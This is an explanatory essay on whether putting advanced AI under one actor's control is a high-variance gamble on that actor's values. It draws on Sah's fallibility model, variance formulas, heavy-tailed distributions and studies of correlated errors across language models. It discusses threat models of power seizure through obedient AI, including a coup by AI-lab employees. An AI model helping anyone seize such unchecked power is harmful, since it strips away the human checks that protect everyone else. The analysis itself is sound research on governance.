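# Centralized control of advanced AI as a high-variance bet on one actor's values

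## The argument and the terms it uses

Centralized control of advanced AI is a possible future in which one person, or one group acting as a unit, decides what the most powerful AI systems do. Today, several companies in more than one country build the most capable systems, and governments can still overrule them. But if AI becomes much better than people at research, strategy and weapons design, whoever controls it may gain power over everyone else.

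Much of the debate about AI risk is about whether AI systems will do what anyone wants. Even if engineers solve that problem, and every system reliably does what its controller tells it to do, is it wise to let one actor control the most powerful system?

A well-known argument against centralizing control of advanced AI rests on an analogy with investing. Someone who puts all their savings into one company may get rich or lose everything, while someone who buys shares in a hundred companies gets something close to the average return. Giving one actor control over the long-run future looks like investing in a single company, because the whole outcome depends on what that actor turns out to want and how good their judgment is, whereas dividing control among many actors looks like holding a portfolio.

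### What obedience leaves open

The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) starts from the optimistic position that science and technology have so far done far more good than harm, and that engineers can build AI that follows the words and intent of its instructions and reports faithfully on what it does. It argues that even if both are true, nothing guarantees a good result.

A perfectly obedient AI carries out any order its controller gives, so it will work as well on a plan to cure malaria as on a plan to jail the controller's critics. In both cases it is "aligned" in one common sense of the word, which is that the system does what its controller intends. An AI with good values of its own would refuse to help jail the critics, so it would not be fully obedient.

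Rulers have always had to work through other people, which has been a check on them. Soldiers, clerks and engineers can refuse, leak or stall, so a ruler's bad idea has to get past many people with their own values before it is carried out. Obedient AI that can do all those jobs removes this check, for good plans as well as bad ones, so the controller's own values matter much more.

The controller's competence also matters. A ruler can sincerely want everyone to flourish but be disastrously wrong about what that requires. An AI adviser could point out the mistake, but the ruler decides whether to ask and whether to listen.

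### The dispute in 2026

Sam Altman, who may end up holding some of this power as head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has publicly argued against concentrating it. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described one future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and another, which he called much better, in which people hold power in a decentralized way. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a few companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*. He suggested this could happen if people frightened of AI escaping human control agree to trade away liberty for safety. In a September post, covered by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare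 him most*, he described a "narrow middle path" between losing control to AI and concentrating power in one person, company or country. Altman has also called control by a single company or government "very, very bad", but the news site News Anyway noted the awkward fact that he runs one of the few organizations able to build such systems and keeps its models proprietary.

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In the Singleton world there is one ultra-powerful AI, and its builders are both the most trustworthy people and the first to succeed. In the Plural world almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from many capable parties checking one another. Naam favours Plural and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI too dangerous for it. In an interview, *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) said he would change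 his position if he really believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. He also acknowledges that many AI safety thinkers would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that this preference can seem reasonable to anyone who, like him, takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he calls it one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. The boldest defenders of concentration go beyond restricting access and argue that even putting one person in charge may be the least bad option, because a secure ruler would probably turn out decent and a world full of rival AI-armed actors would not stay stable.

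### The terms

Naam's two terms don't quite fit the question about obedience. In his Singleton world, safety comes from building human thriving into the AI's design. That question concerns an AI that does whatever its owner orders, so the terms below are about who gives the orders.

*Single control* means that one person or one unified group decides how to use the most powerful AI, and nobody can overrule them. Before radio, a captain in mid-ocean came close to having this kind of control over the ship. *Plural control* means that many actors with different values each hold power that none of the others can override. Neighbours who each own their house are an example, since each can paint the front door any colour even if the others object.

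A *power-holder* is a person or group with a real share of control over the long-run future. On the small scale of a family firm, the cousin with a fifth of the votes is a power-holder, and the employee who drops notes into the suggestion box is not. This matters for claims about access. Altman's stated goal is to put general AI into the hands of as many people as possible, but if one company can switch off a billion users, those users are customers living under single control. (Altman seems aware of the gap. His principles also call for democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI, and not only AI labs.)

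A *draw* is the values and competence that a power-holder turns out to have, treated as the result of a chance process. The word "chance" here refers to how little everyone else knows about these traits, not to a literal lottery for choosing rulers. For example, tenants face a draw when their building is sold, because the new landlord already has a character but the tenants only find out what it is when something goes wrong, such as the boiler breaking.

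*Expected value* is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A coin flip that pays ten dollars for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of five dollars, although no single flip pays that amount.

*Variance* and *standard deviation* measure how widely the outcomes spread around that average. Suppose two bus lines both average 30 minutes. One takes 28 or 32 minutes, equally often, and the other takes 10 or 50, also equally often. The difference matters a great deal to a passenger with a train to catch. The variance is the average of the squared distances between each trip's time and the mean, which is 4 for the steady line and 400 for the erratic one. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 2 minutes for the steady line and 20 minutes for the erratic one.

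*Correlation* is the degree to which power-holders' values or errors go together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are identical. Two ice cream stands on the same beach have their bad days together, while an ice cream stand and a dentist mostly don't. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman told the podcaster Raj Shamani that the world does much better with several competing AI efforts that take slightly different approaches. The benefit depends largely on how much those approaches differ, because five companies with nearly the same outlook may amount to little more than one independent draw.

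*Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions are practically impossible to change for a very long time. The street plan of an old city is a mild example, because the lanes can stay where they were eight hundred years ago even after the houses and their owners are gone.

### The premises, and how each could fail

With these terms the argument takes five steps.

1. Possible controllers of advanced AI differ in their values and their competence, and the differences matter for how the future goes.
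2. Other people can observe those values and that competence only partly in advance.
3. Under single control, one draw settles the outcome.
4. Under plural control, the outcome reflects something like an average of many draws, and an average varies less than a single draw does.
5. Other things being equal, a narrower spread of outcomes is better.

If all five steps hold, plural control is better, other things being equal. Step 4 is *diversification*, which means dividing a stake among several uncertain prospects so that no single one decides the result.

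Any of the five assumptions could be wrong. People's values differ now but may converge. If almost anyone with secure power, plenty of time and an honest AI adviser would end up with roughly the same values, every draw would give about the same result and the number of draws wouldn't matter. The differences could also matter less if AI creates so much wealth that even a fairly selfish ruler could make everyone else comfortable at a cost too small to notice.

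Partial observation of candidates' values would not be an obstacle if some procedure reliably selected good rulers. In Naam's description of the Singleton world, the builders must be the most trustworthy people and must also win the race, but nothing connects these two requirements. Colleagues and voters can still reduce the uncertainty about a public figure's values by watching that person for decades before they take control, though they can't observe how the person would behave once accountable to nobody.

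One draw settles the outcome only if there is lock-in, meaning that the ruler stays in power and keeps the same values. Otherwise, rulers die, lose power or change their minds, and each successor is a new draw. A bad draw might then mean thirty terrible years, but it would not decide the whole future, as it may under lock-in. An AI that refused certain orders would also make the outcome depend less on one draw, but it would lack the full obedience assumed in the question.

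The averaging premise probably has the most ways to fail. One is correlation, and another is that some outcomes don't average. Altman's principles mention the possibility of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. If a hundred actors hold such a model and ninety-nine behave well, the remaining one may still determine the outcome for everyone. In other cases the best actor determines the outcome, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine and shares it. Power-holders who go to war with one another may produce an outcome worse than any of them wanted.

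Someone can accept every earlier step of the argument and still reject the preference for a narrower spread of outcomes. A person who cares only about expected value has no reason to give anything up for a narrower spread. The contrary attitude, preferring the safer of two prospects with the same average, is called *risk aversion*. Sometimes a wide spread is even better. An ice hockey team that is one goal down in the last minute replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Someone who thinks the future will go badly by default could favor a high-variance bet on AI for the same reason.

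### Spread, average and value

The premises combine two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether dividing control narrows the spread of outcomes, which depends on facts and arithmetic: how much power-holders differ, how their decisions combine, and how long a ruler lasts. The second is whether a narrower spread is better, a question about value that evidence about governments or companies can't answer. An economist who goes strictly by expected value can agree that single control is an enormous gamble without counting that as a reason to avoid it.

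Dividing control can narrow the spread of outcomes without changing their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each possible controller has a 70 percent chance of steering the future to a result worth 80 points out of 100 and a 30 percent chance of steering it to one worth 10. Under single control, the expected value is 59. Now suppose two such actors each control half the future, their draws are independent, and each half goes the way its holder wants. There is a 49 percent chance that both halves go well, for 80 points, a 9 percent chance that both go badly, for 10, and a 42 percent chance that one goes well and the other badly, for 45. The expected value is still 59, but the chance of the worst result has dropped from 30 percent to 9 percent, and the chance of the best from 70 percent to 49 percent.

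The argument from diversification, taken alone, gives no reason to think that plural control is better on average. But many claims in this dispute are about the average. If absolute power corrupts, the average outcome of single control is worse. If rivals spend their resources fighting, the average outcome of plural control is worse. A large enough difference in averages could outweigh any difference in spread. Naam's appeal to history, that plural societies have done the most for people's well-being and freedom, is mainly a claim about averages. So is much of the case for a single ruler as the least bad option. Its defenders can concede that one ruler is a gamble and still expect a world of many AI-armed rivals to turn out worse. Altman's warning that one company's worldview, imposed on everyone, could be "extremely dystopian" concerns the bad end of the range, and somebody could accept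 it while believing that most single rulers would do fine.

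## Dividing control as a form of diversification

The economist Raaj Sah also compared rulers to investments in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), to work out what happens when a society leaves its decisions to a few fallible people or to many. He was writing about governments and planners, not AI, but his reasoning depends on how many people hold power and how much they differ, so it applies to control of AI with little change.

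### Sah's preceptors

Sah uses "preceptor" for anyone with significant authority over a society, such as a political leader, planner or elite bureaucrat. The fewer preceptors a society has, the more centralized it is, and an absolute dictatorship has only one.

All preceptors are fallible, some more than others, and nobody can see these differences clearly before the preceptors take office. Their combined performance in each period helps determine how much capital the society has at the end of it, including skills, buildings and machines. The next period starts from that capital, so the effects of good and bad decisions carry forward.

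Sah then compares this capital to a fortune divided equally among investment managers. The managers are drawn at random from a single pool and work independently. Each earns a random return, which is more likely to be high if the manager is capable. Size makes no difference, so replacing one manager with two of the same ability, each handling half the money, does not change the odds of any possible return on the total.

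The average fortune in any future period is therefore the same however many managers there are, but the fortune is more volatile when there are fewer. This difference in volatility is larger if managers differ greatly in ability, as Sah suspects preceptors do. It is largest between a dictatorship and a society that spreads authority among a great many people.

In a two-year example with invented returns, an owner hires new managers each year, and each manager is equally likely to double the money or return it unchanged. With one manager at a time, a fortune of 1 becomes 1, 2 or 4, and the average is 2.25. With two managers at a time, each holding half, the average is still 2.25, but the standard deviation falls from 1.09 to 0.76.

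The assumption that the owner hires new managers each year matters. Suppose instead that the same people stay for both years, the good ones stay good, and the owner pools the money and splits it evenly again between the two years. A single manager then averages 2.5 and a pair averages 2.375, because a good manager in sole charge compounds the whole fortune. (If each manager keeps reinvesting their own half, the averages are equal again.) So lock-in can give single control a higher mean than Sah's simple version allows, but it also increases the spread, raising the single manager's standard deviation to 1.5.

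Sah claims only that human fallibility, with many other considerations set aside, makes centralized societies more volatile. He doesn't claim that centralized and decentralized societies do equally well on average in practice. He grants that a centralized society can do very well, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung Hee's South Korea, with Idi Amin's Uganda as the opposite case. Testing his claim requires comparing many societies, because one success is no evidence against it and one disaster is not much evidence for it.

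### The arithmetic of independent draws

To model how much each extra power-holder narrows the spread, let each power-holder's draw have mean μ and variance σ², and let the outcome be the simple average of N draws.

Start with the sum of two draws. To get its squared distance from the mean, take the square of one deviation, add the square of the other, and add twice their product. If the draws are independent, a high value for one says nothing about the other, so the product averages out to zero. What remains is the two variances added together. By the same reasoning, the sum of N independent draws has a variance of Nσ². Turning the sum into an average divides every deviation by N, and so every squared deviation by N²:

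variance of the average = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N

The standard deviation is therefore σ/√N, while the mean stays at μ whatever N is.

Suppose that each actor has a 10 percent chance of having good values, and that the outcome is the share of control held by actors with good values, from 0 to 1. With one actor, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. The mean is 0.1, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The formula gives the results for larger numbers of actors.

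| Number of actors | Mean share in good hands | Standard deviation | Chance that no actor is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | about 0.003% |

With a hundred actors, the share of control in good hands falls between 4 and 16 percent about 97 times out of 100. A future with nothing good in it is almost impossible, but so is a mostly good one, which would have a one-in-ten chance under single control. This won't seem like much of an improvement to someone who thinks a future that is one-tenth good is hardly better than a wholly bad one.

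The first few additional actors narrow the spread of outcomes the most. Dividing control among four actors halves the standard deviation, to 0.15, and going from ten actors to a hundred reduces it by much less than going from one to ten. This argument therefore gives a strong reason to prefer ten actors to one but only a weak reason to prefer a million to a thousand, so the case for putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible needs other arguments as well.

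The formula also assumes equal shares. If the shares differ, the variance is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. Suppose one company holds 91 percent of the control and nine others hold 1 percent each. The standard deviation is then 0.27, barely below the 0.30 for a single ruler. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of research on extreme risks, explains that a more even split never widens the spread if the draws are independent, come from the same distribution and have a finite mean.

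### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that all candidates come from the same pool, that their draws are independent, that their effects are additive, and that splitting control neither wastes nor saves anything.

Giving control to a single ruler could change the mean. People might choose more carefully when there is only one post to fill, which would raise it, or the post might go to whoever is most ruthless, which would lower it. And if several power-holders share an ideology or consult the same AI system, their draws are correlated and σ²/N understates the variance of their average.

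Adding up effects makes sense when each power-holder runs a separate part of the future, but not when they decide as a committee. If three actors from the 10 percent pool decide the whole future by majority vote, at least two of them must be good for the future to go well, and the chance of that is 2.8 percent. With eleven voters it is about 0.03 percent. In this pool, voting is worse on average than picking one person at random, because the bad majority nearly always wins. In a pool where 90 percent are good, three voters would get it right 97.2 percent of the time. Sah's model doesn't separate committees from independent control, since his preceptors include officials who may sit on the same committee or answer to the same minister. The σ²/N formula therefore supports a constitution that gives a hundred people an AI each, but not one that gives them one vote each on what a single AI does.

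### A single office and a single factory

Defenders of central planning have always rejected the assumption that size makes no difference. Lenin hoped that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory", as Sah quotes him. Soviet agriculture was supposed to show the advantages. One authority would decide what every farm produced and where resources went, and machine tractor stations would share equipment among the farms. Planners expected the gains from scale and coordination to outweigh the weaker incentives of farmers who no longer worked for themselves. Someone could make a similar case for a single AI project, since it wouldn't duplicate rivals' research or work at cross-purposes with them.

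Sah replies that coordination needs communication, and people communicate badly. A message passed through several intermediaries may turn into a different but equally plausible one. People who interpret data together also tend to shift their interpretations toward the group's, even when they gain nothing by conforming and it makes them wrong. Coordination also causes delays, because if each preceptor has to coordinate with several others, many decisions must wait for other decisions. These delays probably do more damage when circumstances change quickly. Sah concludes that past some point, more coordination does harm.

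Fallible officials can't in practice be combined into a perfectly reliable organization the way engineers might combine unreliable parts into a reliable machine. Moore and Shannon proved that enough imperfect components in the right arrangement make a perfectly reliable system, but Sah points out that "enough" means infinitely many, which implies an infinite cost. Even if officials worked for free, they would still garble what they told one another.

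This reply is stronger against a Soviet ministry than against a ruler served by obedient AI. Copies of one AI system might pass long reports to each other without gossip, fatigue or office politics, and a sole ruler doesn't have to wait for other rulers to agree. But decisions can still pile up waiting for the ruler, and those delays do more harm if AI makes the world change faster. On balance, good AI probably makes Lenin's argument more plausible than it was in his day.

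But gains from scale also widen the spread of outcomes. Suppose central coordination makes everything 20 percent more productive, so that a future under a good single ruler is worth 1.2 instead of 1. In the 10 percent example, the mean rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.36. If a bad ruler's future is harmful rather than worthless, the same efficiency makes the harm 20 percent worse.

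### When averaging does not help

Dividing σ² by N is useful only if σ² is a finite number, and for some chance processes it isn't.

Picture someone standing one metre from an infinitely long, straight wall and kicking a ball toward it at a random angle. Most balls hit the wall near the point straight ahead. A ball that leaves almost parallel to the wall, however, travels an enormous distance first, and these distances are so large that the landing point has no mean and no finite variance. This is a Cauchy distribution. If v is the landing point, measured in metres to the right or left of straight ahead, its probability density is

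p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²))

About 6 percent of kicks land more than 10 metres off, and about 0.06 percent land more than 1,000 metres off. If 100 kicks are averaged, a single one that lands more than 1,000 metres off is normally enough to push the average more than 10 metres off. The chance of at least one such kick in 100 is about 6 percent, so the average is about as likely to be more than 10 metres off as a single kick is. This holds in general, because the average of any number of independent Cauchy draws has exactly the same distribution as one draw.

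*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) compares how averaging works for three distributions. With a bell curve, averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n. With a Cauchy distribution, averaging leaves the spread unchanged, and with the even more extreme Lévy distribution, it increases the spread. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, note that researchers have fitted similarly extreme models, with infinite means, to losses from earthquakes, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and to the returns on some technological innovations.

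When all the extreme outcomes lie on one side, whether diversification helps depends on whether they are gains or losses. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves this for Pareto distributions with infinite mean, in which most draws are modest and a few are gigantic. The average of several such draws is more likely than a single draw to exceed any given level. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore put everything on one draw when the draws are losses, while anyone who prefers larger gains should diversify when they are gains. So dividing control would make the outcome worse if each power-holder could do practically unlimited harm but only limited good, and better in the opposite case.

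### Wilkinson's argument about the future

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the value of the whole future plausibly follows a pattern like this. He starts from a moral view on which a life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it, the value of the future is the total value of all the lives in it, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

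Wilkinson considers a time so distant that we can predict almost nothing specific about what happens after it from present evidence. Life may survive until then, perhaps in many separate clusters around different stars or galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters drift so far apart that no disaster in one can reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying. He then treats total value as proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan. For simplicity, he separately assumes that an average year is equally likely to be good or bad.

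The resulting distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one that behaves the same way in the respects he needs. He calls it the Aquila game, and its density is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. Its extremes are even more extreme than the Cauchy distribution's. Far from the center, a Cauchy outcome 100 times as large is about 100 times as rare, but in the Aquila game it is only about 10 times as rare. The game has no expected value. Someone choosing between two breakfast cereals, neither of which affects the far future, can't even conclude from expected value theory that the choices are equally good, because neither has an expected value to compare.

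Wilkinson admits that his model is very speculative, but he needs only a small probability that it is right, because a mixture of the Aquila game and any ordinary prospect has no expected value, however unlikely the game is. He uses this to answer several objections. Growth may have to stop eventually, but we don't know that it must, and the game already gives zero probability to an infinite total. A physical catastrophe might be able to destroy every cluster at once, but physics might also rule that out. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the distribution is lopsided but no better behaved. A skeptic could still insist on a firm upper limit to how much value the universe can hold, which would restore a mean and a variance. But if the limit were high enough, averages of any realistic number of draws would behave as if it weren't there.

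This seems to defeat the diversification argument. Wilkinson remarks that the average of many independent Aquila games is "just as spread out" as a single one, which understates the problem. The scaling rule in *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) implies that the average of n draws with tails this heavy is roughly n times as spread out as one draw. If each power-holder's contribution were an independent Aquila game, giving ten of them a tenth of the control each would make the future about ten times as volatile as giving one of them all of it.

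In Wilkinson's model, however, the heavy tail comes from how much life there will be, and whether that life goes well is determined separately. Control of AI plausibly affects how well life goes much more than how much of it there is. Suppose the future will contain some amount of life M, the same under any government, and each power-holder is independently as likely to make their part good as bad. A single ruler produces a total of +M or −M. Two rulers with half each produce +M a quarter of the time, −M a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise. The spread is narrower for every possible M, so dividing control still helps, even though nobody can calculate a variance for the total.

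Dividing control helps less if the two halves grow independently. Even though they start out equal, one may end up with a million times as much life as the other, and its ruler would then decide nearly everything. The total still can't be more extreme than it would be if one person ruled both halves.

Wilkinson's argument is a stronger objection to Sah's other claim, that dividing control leaves the mean unchanged, because the distribution may have no mean. One solution is to adopt an attitude to risk that gives extreme outcomes less weight. Wilkinson prefers to stay risk-neutral and extend expected value theory. His extension removes equally small amounts of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the amounts removed shrink to zero. This gives the symmetrical Aquila game a value of zero, as one would expect.

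This repair implies that if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of a good one, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit in the present. By the same reasoning, if either single or plural control made a good far future even slightly more likely, that would outweigh any finite advantage of the other, and the spread of outcomes would not matter. Wilkinson warns that his method may not be able to handle some more complicated models of the future.

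## When the actors share the same values or the same AI advisers

The σ²/N formula assumes that the actors' values are independent draws, but real power-holders may have studied at the same universities or worked for the same company. Learning that one of them has terrible values would then be a reason to worry about the others. Even a fairly modest correlation between their values removes most of the benefit of dividing control among many people.

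### The variance that remains

If every pair of draws has the same correlation r, the product of two different draws' deviations averages rσ², whereas it averages zero when the draws are independent. This is because the correlation between two draws of equal variance is the average product of their deviations divided by that variance.

The variance of a sum of N draws then comes from N squared deviations, which contribute Nσ², and N(N − 1) products, which contribute N(N − 1)rσ². Turning the sum into an average divides everything by N²:

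variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

The variance is σ²/N again when r = 0, and σ² regardless of the number of actors when r = 1. For r between 0 and 1, adding actors shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first, so the variance never falls below rσ².

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a paper on combining language models, represents equal correlation between models as one random component that they all share plus a separate component for each. Averaging cancels out the separate components but leaves the shared one, because it is the same in every model.

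In the earlier example, where each actor has a 10 percent chance of having good values, σ² was 0.09. If r is 0.3, the variance for a hundred actors is 0.09 × (0.3 + 0.7/100), or about 0.028. The standard deviation is about 0.17, compared with 0.03 for independent draws.

The *effective number* of draws is the number of independent draws that would produce the same variance:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

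A hundred actors with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent draws. Adding more actors barely raises that number, because its limit, 1/r, is also about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for someone who consults several sources with related errors, and describes them as "remarkably low".

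| Number of actors | Standard deviation if r = 0 | Standard deviation if r = 0.3 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 3.3 |

The correlation between actors' values doesn't determine how likely they are to all have bad values. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a hundred actors all follow one leader, who has the usual 10 percent chance of having good values, and a 70 percent chance that they are independent. The chance that none of them has good values is then 27 percent. Suppose instead that they share a culture with a 27 percent chance of being healthy. In a healthy culture each person has a 37 percent chance of having good values, and in an unhealthy one nobody does. The chance that none of the hundred has good values is then 73 percent, although the average,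 the correlation and the standard deviation are the same in both cases. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more AI models, how often pairs of them fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do.

### Colleagues and cultures

People who seize power together are likely to be very similar. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how many power-holders would be best for the long-run future. It assumes that they differ from one another about as much as two people picked at random from everyone alive, which it calls a major limitation. If employees of an AI lab staged a coup, for example, the new rulers would probably be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds. The essay suggests that the problem is less serious if power ends up with a broader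 class, such as owners of capital.

Suppose ten colleagues take control and the correlation between any two of them is 0.8 (an invented number). They count as 1.22 independent draws, so the outcome is nearly as uncertain as under a dictator. Adding ten more colleagues of the same kind raises the effective number only to 1.23. Replacing five of the original ten with people from an unrelated group, who also have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, raises it to about 2.4.

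A shared culture correlates power-holders' draws only to the extent that people are uncertain how good its values are. If everyone knew that a culture reliably produced kind people, this would raise the mean for all its members without correlating their draws. But people judge their own culture by standards they learned from it, so they may be more confident in its values than they should be.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider why liberal and democratic values have spread so widely. One possible explanation is that they spread in a single, largely accidental wave of change, and that different values might have spread if the industrial revolution had happened in China or Germany had won the Second World War. If this is right, billions of people believe in democracy because of what was effectively one historical accident.

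People also have practical reasons to conform, and these can eventually change what they believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it heavily to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Power-holders whom nobody can override would feel much less such pressure, so under plural control their values might slowly drift apart.

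### The same few AI systems

If power-holders rely on AI, their draws could be correlated even if they live in different countries and have never met. If they all ask the same system how to prevent a famine and it gives bad advice, they will probably all make the same mistake. Using systems from different companies helps only if those systems make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It used two datasets, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time in the first dataset and 60 percent in the second, compared with the 13 and 33 percent expected if models chose at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had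 more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and good independent recruiters would have rejected them too, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

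Several 2026 papers measure how many independent opinions a panel of AI models is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent voters. Adding more similar models, however many, couldn't raise this above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. With independent voters of the same individual accuracy, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

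People aren't independent judges either. On Kohli's three sets of questions, the effective number of independent judges was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models. If these results carry over to other kinds of advice, which is uncertain, power-holders who replaced their human advisers with AI would lose about half the independence they had.

Choosing AI advisers from different companies makes their errors less correlated, but the remaining correlation is substantial. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and differences in model family or prompt style didn't explain their shared errors. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges whose training differed only in its random seed, and averaged 0.24 between different models.

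AI models also fail all together more often than their pairwise correlations would suggest. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems and found that every model failed on 5.2 percent of them, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. The exact ratio is uncertain because all the models failed on only 17 problems. On questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the others often outvoted it. Small models also make similar errors in rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error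 Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' errors, on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.

Power-holders who all rely on one excellent AI adviser can be safer than power-holders who each rely on a different bad one, even though better models have been found to make more similar errors. Diversification cannot reduce variance below rσ², where r is the correlation between power-holders' mistakes and σ is the standard deviation of those mistakes, and better advice should reduce σ. Suppose improved AI doubles the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 but halves the standard deviation. The minimum variance then falls from 0.3σ² to 0.15σ².

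### From similar answers to similar values

Most of the questions in these tests have right answers, but many of a ruler's choices would not. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They used software to score how similar the answers were, on a scale where randomly paired answers get about 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones get 1. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

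Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores overstate how alike the models are. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they can score highly even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs passed 0.8, the main threshold in the reanalysis. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But the original study didn't collect human answers, so it doesn't show whether the models are more alike than people, who have also long compared time to a river.

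Whether AI makes its users more alike is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. The randomized trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models made people's writing more uniform and could influence the views they expressed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns. In the simulated discussions of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to stay neutral pulled group members' opinions away from the extremes, though real groups may respond differently.

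In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with money at stake after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but there was no detectable difference in donation decisions between the groups. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed politics in small groups with the help of AI-suggested messages. How often they used the suggestions wasn't significantly related to how far their views ended up from those of the people around them.

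Personalized AI could keep people's views apart. The 1,000 participants in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy and persuasive. If people in power choose their AI the same way, a nationalist and a cosmopolitan may each end up with an AI adviser that makes them more certain of their views.

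This evidence is stronger on shared mistakes than on shared values. Tests of correlated error need known correct answers, which nobody has for ethics. Two opposing generals who get the same wrong weather forecast from the same AI will both be caught in the storm, but they will still want opposite outcomes to the battle. Common advisers could therefore make power-holders' competence highly correlated while leaving their values almost independent. Obedient AI makes this more likely, since it helps each of them pursue whatever they already want. None of these experiments involved someone with secure power over the long-run future and years to discuss it with an AI.

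### Would reflection lead everyone to the same view?

People might also end up with the same values because they all discover the same moral truth. If everyone would reach the correct view after enough thought and good advice, and would act on it, σ would be zero and one ruler would be no riskier than a thousand. If everyone would reach the same view but nobody could tell in advance whether it was correct, r would be 1. A thousand rulers would then be as risky as one, because they would all be right or wrong together.

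MacAskill and Moorhouse call the first possibility "WAM-convergence", short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. They accept that if the idea is right, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of going well. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed in it.

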